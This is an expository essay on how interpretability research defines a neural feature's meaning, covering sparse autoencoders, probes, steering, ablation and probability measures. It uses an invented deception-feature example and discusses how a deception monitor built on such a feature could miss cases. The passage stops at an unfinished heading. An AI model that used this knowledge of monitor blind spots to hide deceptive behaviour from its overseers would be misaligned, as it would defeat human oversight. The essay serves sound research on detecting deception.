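# What a neural feature means: definitions by observation, by intervention and by shifts in probability

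## Features, conditioning, intervening and comparing distributions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, governed by numbers that are set by training rather than by hand. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Much of the work consists of finding and naming features, which are units or directions inside the network whose strength on a given input can be measured as a single number. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) named one feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet "Golden Gate Bridge" and linked others to lying, deception and power-seeking. They also warned against reading too much into the deception features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them.

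A name like "deception" is a claim about a feature, and it may be false. Whether it is true depends partly on how we define a feature's meaning. Researchers have proposed several definitions, all of which use the same few ideas about networks and probability.

### Internal states and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the internal state, and passes that list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, each layer computes something from the state and adds the result back in. The state at any depth is the starting list plus everything earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.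 At the end, the model converts the state into a probability for every possible next token.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, one of the many numbers that a layer computes. Some neurons respond mainly to one concept, but many respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction assigns a weight to every entry of the internal state, and the weighted sum of the entries, sometimes adjusted further, is the feature's activation. (Many papers also use "activations" for the whole internal state.) A feature fires when its activation is above a stated threshold, which a person or a training procedure has to set.

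Researchers disagree about what the word "feature" should mean. Some use it for the primitives of the algorithm that the network runs, which are like the variables a programmer tries to recover from a compiled program. Others use it for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a review. In daily work, a feature is often whatever a particular tool returns. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this last usage and leaves open how such units relate to human concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion to a distinction that philosophers already have terms for. The vehicle of a representation is the internal component that carries information, and the content is what the information is about. For example, one direction inside Claude 3 Sonnet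 is a vehicle whose content is the Golden Gate Bridge.

Definitions also differ in how much they require. Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts the concept and causally affects it, so nothing counts as a deception feature until someone has shown both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) requires much less. It defines a feature as a subspace of the network's representation and treats whether the feature means anything as a separate empirical question. This second definition is better for asking whether a feature has the right name, because the first settles that question by definition.

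### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The tool behind most named features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes the internal state h and computes an activation for each feature i:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation above, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the state from the activations:

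ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the rebuilt state in proportion to its activation, and c is another constant. Training penalises both the squared distance between h and ĥ and the total size of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the internal state, leaving up to about a third unexplained.

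A feature of this kind has two vectors, an encoder direction and a decoder direction. According to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, the decoder directions fix the pieces into which one decomposes the state, and the encoder directions compute how much of each piece is present. The encoder direction thus determines when the feature fires, while the decoder direction is what later layers would receive from it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two corresponding ways to interpret a feature. Interpreters can find the inputs that activate it most strongly, or they can intervene with the decoder direction and observe what happens.

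SAEs have not settled the dispute over what "feature" means. Templeton and colleagues found that most features did not correspond closely to single neurons, since for 82% of those they sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But the features also depended on the size of the dictionary, and one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Anyone who takes features to be the network's own primitives has to say which of the three counts is correct. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single correct answer, and suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The dependence on dictionary size is at least evidence against treating any one dictionary as an inventory of the concepts in the model.

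With a probe the order of work is reversed. The researcher picks a concept first, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier or regression to read the concept from the internal state. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

where w and b come from training on the labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction, for instance a probability. The direction w, with its activation w · h, is then a feature in the thin sense, and it arrives with its name attached. An SAE feature gets its name afterwards, from whoever inspects it.

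One can also write to a direction instead of reading from it. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the internal state partway through the computation and lets the later layers carry on:

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. To ablate SAE feature i, one either subtracts aᵢdᵢ from the state, which is equivalent to setting the activation to zero, or replaces the activation with its average over some set of inputs (mean ablation). Templeton and colleagues instead amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When they held it at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

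The same direction can be used both to read a model's internal state and to change it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the direction is the average internal state over prompts a model refuses minus the average over matched prompts it complies with. The state's component along this direction correlates with refusal, and adding or removing the direction can change whether the model refuses. These are separate findings, and they require two different kinds of probability.

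### Seeing a value and setting it

Here, a is the value of an activation and y is the outcome of interest. The ordinary conditional probability p(y | a) is the probability of y among cases where the activation has the value a. It equals the share of cases with both y and a, divided by the share of cases with a. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, p(y | do(a)) is the probability of y after someone sets the activation to a.

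The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains intervening with a gas grill. Normally the gas level and the igniter determine the flame. Intervening on the flame means setting it by a process that overrides those causes and leaves every other mechanism alone, such as pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, but the gas knob stays where it was.

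Suppose the cook at the grill has guests on 20 of 100 evenings and sets out extra plates on exactly those evenings. The flame is high on all 20 of them and on 10 of the 80 evenings without guests. A neighbour who sees a high flame should expect extra plates with probability 20/30, or about 67%. A neighbour who makes the flame high on a random evening should expect them with probability 20%, the same as before. These probabilities differ because the guests are a common cause of the plates and the flame. For the meat, seeing a high flame and setting it high may well lead to the same prediction, because the flame cooks the meat either way.

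In a language model, the text is the common cause. A passage x determines the activation, and it also influences the output along many routes that bypass the feature. This makes it possible to write both quantities as averages over passages:

p(y | a) = Σₓ p(x | a) p(y | x)

p(y | do(a)) = Σₓ p(x) p(y | x, do(a))

In the first line, the model is unchanged and the average covers only passages that produce the activation a. The second line keeps the full original distribution of passages but changes the model's computation on each one. The definitions do not guarantee that the two results are equal.

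The comparison also depends on what y is. If y is a property of the model's output, such as the next word or whether the model refuses, both observing an activation and setting it can shift the probability of y. If y is a property of the passage, such as whether somebody in it is lying, only observing the activation can shift that probability, because setting an activation does not change the text.

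Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which conclusions each quantity supports. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), refusal can be decoded from the internal state at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the state and the refusal. If p(y | do(h)) differs from p(y), intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but this does not identify the refusal mechanism or show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They add a third, harder kind of question, the counterfactual: for a particular prompt that the model complied with, which change to the internal state would have made it refuse?

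### How far apart two distributions are

Seeing or setting an activation moves a probability distribution, and researchers often want one number for how far. The number always compares the new distribution P with a reference distribution Q, usually the one that held beforehand. Two measures come up repeatedly. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

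The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q, then averaging these logarithms using the probabilities under P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if some outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

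Total variation distance is simpler:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q. It ranges from 0 to 1, and swapping P and Q doesn't change it.

For the neighbour who only looked, the probability of extra plates went from 20% to 67%. The total variation distance is 0.47. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.51 with natural logarithms, and that of the old from the new is 0.46. For the neighbour with the kerosene, the probability of extra plates did not change, so both measures are zero. Each is calculated only from the two lists of probabilities, so it doesn't show how either list came about. A KL divergence of 0.51 could come from observing or from intervening,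 and a paper that reports one has to state which it was. Barez and colleagues similarly note that information-theoretic measures quantify how a model encodes information but do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

The two measures can also rank shifts differently, especially when an outcome is rare. If Q gives some outcome a chance of one in a billion and P gives it 1%, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 0.15. Changing a fair coin to one that lands heads 77% of the time gives about the same KL divergence, but a total variation distance of 0.27. The choice of measure therefore matters for deception, which is rare in most text.

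### Ten thousand passages

In an example with invented figures, human readers go through 10,000 passages of text and agree that 100 involve deception and 9,900 do not. A researcher runs a language model on every passage, using a fixed threshold to decide whether one SAE feature fires. The feature fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive passages and on 180 of the others.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
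|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No deception | 180 | 9,720 | 9,900 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

The researcher now has to decide what the feature means and write a label. "Deception" is the obvious candidate, since the feature misses only ten of the deceptive passages. But most of the passages on which it fires contain no deception, and the researcher has not yet read those 180 to see what they have in common. Nor has anyone steered with the feature or ablated it, so the table does not show how changing its activation would affect what the model does.

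## A feature's meaning as the inputs on which it fires

The researcher with the 10,000 passages could read the 270 on which the feature fires and look for what distinguishes them from the rest. Under the observational definition, that difference is the feature's meaning. A feature with activation a and threshold t means whatever distinguishes p(x | a > t), the distribution of passages on which it fires, from p(x), the reference distribution of all passages.

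The passage fixes the activation, so conditioning on a firing only drops the passages below the threshold and scales up all the others by the same factor:

p(x | a > t) = p(x) / P(a > t) if a(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

Conditioning on a > t excludes the passages at or below the threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The share of passages with some property c can change, and the ratio p(c | a > t) / p(c) measures by how much. Deception appears in 1% of all the passages and a third of the 270 on which the feature fires, a ratio of about 33. A high ratio doesn't single out one label, because other properties may become more common too. For example, if the liars in these passages mostly speak in dialogue, quotation marks will be more common among the 270. A good label also has to account for the 180 passages without deception. If most of them described conjuring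 tricks and poker hands, "concealment" would be a better name than "deception".

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for a useful set of features. The first, a version of this view, is that we can describe when each feature is active in a way that makes sense on diverse data, including texts written specially to test the description. The second is that we can interpret what changing a feature does to later layers. The third is that the features together explain a significant part of what the layer under study does. The strict observational view uses only the first condition to define a feature's meaning.

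### Writing and scoring a label

A dictionary can hold millions of features, so language models do most of the labelling. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces the standard procedure to work on neurons by Bills and colleagues in 2023. Researchers run the network over a corpus, record the activations, pick out passages on which the feature fires, and ask a language model to label the feature by what those passages have in common. Another model, given only the label, then tries to predict the feature's activations on other text.

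In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical method to describe features and score the descriptions. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the sequences that activated it most strongly, and the model wrote a short description such as "sentiment terms". They tested the description on 50 sequences on which the feature fired, at varying strengths, and 50 random sequences on which it did not fire. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini read the description and guessed which sequences the feature fired on, and the score was the share of correct guesses.

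The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter. The model that writes the label receives up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, and the test passages come from separate articles. Two models from different companies test each other's labels. Some test passages are deliberately hard because they activate a feature with a similar decoder direction but not the feature being labeled. A label that is too broad might do well against random text but fail on these passages.

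*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms the predictions can take. In simulation, the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it predicts whether a passage contains any token on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature fires on the marked tokens.

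A scorer can sometimes do well on these tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The software had marked about 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that counted the marks, given the number the software put on inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages) of 0.969. The language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. On 500 features that Chen had held back, a rule that estimated that number from the marks scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

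This does not prove that the language models used the shortcut, and the one scorer tested did no worse when Chen removed the clues from the marks. On passages cut at random points, another scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it had the real label and 0.013 when it had a shuffled one, so the labels do carry information. But a raw score of 0.84 on the stored runs is weak evidence for a label when counting marks gets 0.97. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score a rule can get without the label.

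### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a feature's firing matches a concept. Precision is the share of firings on which the concept is present, p(c | a > t). Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature fires, p(a > t | c). For the feature in the example and the label "deception":

precision = 90 / 270 = 1/3

recall = 90 / 100 = 0.9

Interpretability papers often call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". "Specificity" can mislead because in medicine it means the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. By that definition, the feature's specificity is 9,720 out of 9,900, or 98%, even though two out of three of its firings are false alarms.

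The usual way of scoring labels measures precision much better than recall. Suppose a perfect judge of deception receives the label and predicts that the feature fires on exactly the deceptive passages. Half the test passages are active and half are inactive. The judge is right about a third of the active ones and nearly all of the inactive ones, since only 10 of the 9,730 inactive passages are deceptive. The expected score is 66.6%. A feature that fires on only 10 deceptive passages and 20 others has the same precision, but its recall is 0.1 instead of 0.9. The judge's expected score is still 66.2%, because deception is so rare that a random sample of 50 inactive passages will usually contain no deceptive ones.

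### A likelihood test for Arabic script

To calculate precision or recall, someone has to know where the concept occurs. Bricken and colleagues made this easy by choosing concepts that a simple program can recognise. They trained SAEs on a transformer with a single layer, and one of the resulting features fired on Arabic script. They gave each piece of text s the score

log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

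which is high when s is much more common in Arabic script than in the corpus as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script), the factor by which seeing s raises the probability of Arabic script. The researchers then broke down the feature's activations by this score.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and a yes-or-no version of the Arabic score was 0.74.

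Similar tests gave correlations of 0.8 for a DNA feature, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Some of the shortfall came from the tests. The base64 test also accepted hexadecimal strings, which had their own feature. The DNA test rejected sequences that contained spaces, and when Bricken and colleagues looked at sample disagreements between the test and the feature, the feature was nearly always right.

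They acknowledged that they had picked these features because they were easy to analyse. An abstract concept such as deception can't be identified by the alphabet a text uses. Templeton and colleagues found that the likelihood test did not extend to abstract features, so they had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each feature they studied closely, using a written scale for how well the text matched the label. The strongest activations matched very well. With an abstract concept, though, a precision figure can only be as good as the grader's judgement of what counts as a case.

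### Why define meaning this way

The observational definition takes little compute to apply. One pass over a corpus records the activations of every feature, and researchers can reuse the records to test any number of labels and thresholds. Every recorded state also comes from the model reading text, so researchers don't have to worry that an odd result comes from forcing the model into a state that no text would produce.

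This definition also suits detectors. A monitor that raises an alarm when a deception feature fires reads the model's activations without changing them. The people running it need to know how often its alarms are correct (precision) and what share of deception cases it catches (recall). They can't measure either by amplifying the feature and watching the model's behaviour.

Observation can also include new inputs written to test a label. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, and they wrote inputs to separate the possible labels. The feature fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It also fired on division by zero, which is an error but not a typo, and did not fire on typos in English prose. They settled on the label "code error" without altering any activations, although they suspected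 that other features covered other kinds of errors. They ran separate steering experiments to test whether the label also predicted the effect of altering the feature.

### The choice of corpus

Since p(x) is part of the definition, the same feature can have different meanings on different corpora. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

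Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held top examples or random sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. But both annotators also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, though there was no reason to expect those directions to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region therefore tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. For BERT, at least, almost any direction should have top examples that share a pattern, so finding one is poor evidence that a particular direction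 is special.

Their advice was to test on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to the illusion in a similar way. Its experiments used The Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text, and the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the collection, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper also acknowledges that a neuron might reach its highest activations in only one kind of text, and then the illusion could return.

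A broad corpus doesn't remove the dependence on p(x), even when the label stays the same. Suppose the feature from the example keeps firing on 90% of deceptive passages and 1.8% of others. Its precision is 85% if deception makes up 10% of a new corpus, but only 5% if deception makes up 0.1%. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate avoids this problem because neither depends on how common deception is, though both still depend on which kinds of deceptive and honest text the corpus contains. A precision figure for a deception feature therefore means little without a description of the corpus used to measure it, and that corpus should resemble the text the monitor will process.

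### Strong and weak activations

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but a feature with a low threshold fires mostly on inputs that activate it more weakly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning if one reads only the top examples, but several if one also reads weaker ones. They divided the range of activations into 11 equal bands and sampled from each. Examples from the higher bands fitted the labels better.

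SAE features also match their labels less well when they fire weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, fires weakly on similar bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. They also suggest that the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, that other features may interfere, or that the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths.

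They were not too concerned, since the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain the behaviour, but a detector needs a threshold, and every firing above it counts the same. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but can only lower recall. If a higher threshold left the example feature firing on 60 deceptive passages and 15 others, precision would rise from 1/3 to 0.8 and recall would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed case is.

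Top examples can also mislead even when they all fit the proposed label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a feature that researchers matched to the concept "sports ball" in a collection of labelled photographs, using F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The four images that activated the feature most were all about tennis. They fit "ball" and "tennis" equally well. More images like these would not show which label is right, but photographs of footballs and of empty tennis courts would help.

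### Cases that a feature misses

A precise feature may still fail to fire on most cases of its concept. Tian and colleagues devised a test for this that doesn't require writing a label. They collected 15 snippets of text on which a feature fired and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. The researchers had to exclude rare features and those that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. The true figures could therefore be higher or lower. A feature for something as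 uncommon as deception could easily have been excluded.

A defender of the observational definition can reply that an insensitive feature simply means something narrower than its label. If so, the texts on which it fires should differ visibly from the ones it misses. Tian and colleagues gave human judges 62 generated texts on which features with high interpretability scores had failed to fire. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts on which the features did fire. If the features do have narrower meanings, the judges couldn't see them in most of these texts.

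Feature absorption is one known cause of missed inputs. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". Training penalises activations, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by using only the specific feature on "short", and the general feature then doesn't fire on that word. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the general feature fires on seven out of ten words that start with S, a recall of 70%. A deception feature could miss cases of financial fraud in the same way if the dictionary also had a feature for fraud, and its top examples would give a reader no reason to suspect this.

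Features are less sensitive in larger dictionaries. In Tian and colleagues' tests, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. But Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts get their own features only in larger dictionaries, so anyone looking for a rare concept may have to accept features that miss more of its cases.

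Several features together can cover cases that a single feature misses. When the Arabic feature failed to fire on the prefix "al-", another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a game-playing agent, groups of features jointly covered most cases of a concept, even when each feature had to meet a strict precision requirement. But a group also combines its members' false alarms. If the features fire on many of the same true cases but make different mistakes, the group can be less precise than any of its members.

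Groups of features also miss some instances of a concept. In simulations with ten underlying concepts, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some features that fired on a concept by itself stopped firing when it appeared with another. The effect was mild with 100 concepts, the most realistic setting. In a test on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared combinations of SAE features with a linear probe. The probe reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations from two kinds of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The probe had the advantage of more supervision, but its score shows that the network's internal state contained information that the SAE features did not fully recover. Low recall in an SAE feature therefore doesn't prove that the model fails to represent the concept.

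### Random networks and frozen dictionaries

An SAE might pick up patterns in the text even if the network had learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a new SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "nature", and the others made little sense. The researchers concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

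Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the smaller models, features from randomised networks got lower label scores than features from trained ones. The gap narrowed in larger models, and in the largest the two sets of results overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each occurrence of a token with fresh random noise, so that repeated tokens no longer shared a representation. Scores then fell to near chance, as expected. One possible explanation for the main result is that words are already sparse, each appearing only occasionally, and random layers preserve that sparsity.

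In trained networks, the features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average label score fails to show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

Under the observational definition, a feature in a random network that fires only on "nature" means "nature", and its label has high precision and high recall. The result is therefore consistent with the definition, but it shows that a good label isn't enough to conclude, as people often do, that the network has learned the concept and computes with it.

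Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they started the decoder directions at random and kept each within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 of its starting point. The average label score was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. This version still left room for learning, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees and the encoder was free to learn. Freezing the encoder directions is a more relevant test of observational meaning, since the encoder determines when a feature fires. The labels did much worse on that test, with only about 30% of the features scoring above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of these features still had sensible labels, so a sensible label can arise without a learned encoder direction. But learning evidently accounts for much of the normal score. Korznikov and colleagues describe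 their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a component would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. With SAE features as the inputs and outputs, the table had far fewer large entries in trained networks than in random ones. This is evidence of learned computation, but it depends on how the network responds to changes, not just on which inputs make a feature fire.

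Whether a feature belongs to the model or to the data may not matter for a detector, as long as the detector keeps working. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* describes a hypothetical case in which it would fail. Researchers train an SAE on a language model playing the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization, and find a feature that fires on strategic deception. The model has no such feature. Its deception comes from a more general "power dynamics" feature, and the cases in these two games happen to lie along one direction. A monitor built on that direction could have excellent precision and recall on both games and still miss deception that the "power dynamics" feature produces in other settings. Labelled cases of deception from those settings could reveal the problem, which more data from the games would not.

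## A feature's meaning as what changes when it is altered

Under the interventional definition, a feature's meaning is what the model does differently when a researcher changes the feature's activation. The researcher has to make this change to find out what the feature does inside the model, because alarms from a monitor that reads the feature don't show that, even if they are always right.

Researchers often measure the difference in logits, the scores that a model computes for every possible next token just before turning them into probabilities. Let f(x) be the list of logits after passage x, and let f(x; E) be the list when an edit E changes the feature and leaves the rest of the state alone. The effect on that passage is

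Δ(x) = f(x; E) − f(x)

In its simplest form, the definition takes the average over a reference distribution of passages:

M = Σₓ p(x) Δ(x)

If amplifying the example feature raised the logits of "lie", "pretend" and "trick" across many passages, M would support the label "deception".

Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that an SAE learns to rebuild states that later layers compute with, so its features inherit roles in that computation. This supports defining a feature by what changes when it is altered, because a list of inputs doesn't reveal those roles. For example, a feature that fires on every lie in a corpus might help the model continue the lie or write a suspicious reply from the person being lied to, and someone who only reads the passages couldn't tell which.

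But M is undefined until someone chooses the edit, the passages and the measure of output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that papers often leave these choices implicit.

### Edits to a single feature

For an SAE feature with activation a and decoder direction d, the usual edits all have the same form:

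h̃ = h + (a′ − a)d

Here a′ is the new activation, which is 0 for zero-ablation, an average for mean-ablation, and the feature's value on another prompt for patching. Steering adds the same amount α whatever the activation was. These edits all move the state along one line, but they differ in how far and in which direction they move it.

Suppose the example feature has an activation of 6 on some deceptive passage. With invented averages, the edits would be:

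| Edit | New activation | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −6d |
| Mean-ablation, using all passages | 0.1 | −5.9d |
| Mean-ablation, using deceptive passages | 5 | −1d |
| Patching from a more deceptive passage | 8 | +2d |
| Steering with α = 20 | 26 | +20d |

The two mean-ablations differ because replacing a value with an average deletes only the information that varies across the reference distribution, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every reference passage is deceptive, the average still indicates that deception is present. A researcher who ablated with that average might see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the feature has nothing to do with deception.

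For whole components of a network, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers mean-ablation slightly more principled than zero-ablation, because zero has no special meaning there. For an SAE feature, zero means that the feature is inactive, as it is on most tokens. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists both options for dictionary features. It also separates an ablation in which all later parts of the model recompute their outputs from one that follows only the direct path to a chosen component and so leaves out effects that pass through the components in between.

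Zero-ablation and steering also affect different passages. If the example feature's threshold is zero, ablating it changes nothing on the 9,730 passages where it doesn't fire, so the average effect of ablation over all 10,000 passages is 2.7% of the average over the 270 where it does. Steering affects all 10,000. Zero-ablation therefore measures what the feature contributes where it is naturally active. Steering measures what the feature would do if it were stronger, including on passages where it doesn't normally fire.

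Another option, resampling, replaces the feature's activation with its value on a randomly chosen passage, repeats this many times and averages the effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from mean-ablation, which averages the activations first and then measures a single effect. Suppose later layers react only to activations above 6, and the feature is at 0 on half the reference passages and at 10 on the other half. The mean, 5, never causes a reaction, but half of the resampled values do.

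Patching can also run in two directions. Given a prompt on which a model lies and a similar one on which it tells the truth, a researcher can copy the feature's activation from the honest run into the lying run and check whether the model still lies, or copy it the other way and check whether the model starts to lie. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score answers, associates the first kind of test with necessity and the second with sufficiency. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on some distribution, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in some context.

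Removing a feature (ablation) and adding it can give different results when features are redundant. If either of two features is enough to make a model lie, removing one changes nothing, but adding one to an honest run produces a lie. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore avoids ablation and steers each feature in both directions. Because the steering strength is only a convention, the paper draws conclusions from an effect's direction and consistency, not its size.

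Damage from an ablation can also overstate what a component contributes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where the model loses information about the passage, from spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers false or contradictory information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, the damage from this constant was 33% of that from mean-ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zero-ablation. Any constant removes all the component's information about the passage, so they attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. The components were much larger than SAE features, and the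 proportions may differ for a single feature.

### The size of the edit and the features left alone

A larger edit to a feature does not always produce more of the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found an example in Gemma-2-2B. From the texts that activated the feature most, they had labelled it as one for disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. They asked the model introspective questions, such as which question fascinates it. Without steering, 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer and 6% spoke as a collective "we". When they steered moderately against the feature, disclaimers fell to 61% and every answer used "we". The text remained as varied as before, so the steering had not simply broken the model. The label "AI disclaimer" covers the drop in disclaimers, but no one would have predicted the switch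 to "we" from it.

They saw a similar switch in another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but there only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition at the strength where the voice changed. They screened the 50 top-ranked features in that model and found no further clean case. It is therefore unclear how often features switch like this.

The result of an edit also depends on the activity of other features. In the Qwen model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left tomato soup recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three produced answers with the right layout but meaningless codes where the ingredients should be. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers, against none of 360 when they suppressed five other sets of three features with the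 same total strength. Those other sets damaged the text in other ways. The interventional definition is based on altering one feature at a time, so the meaning it would give each of these three features omits their combined effect.

### The baseline

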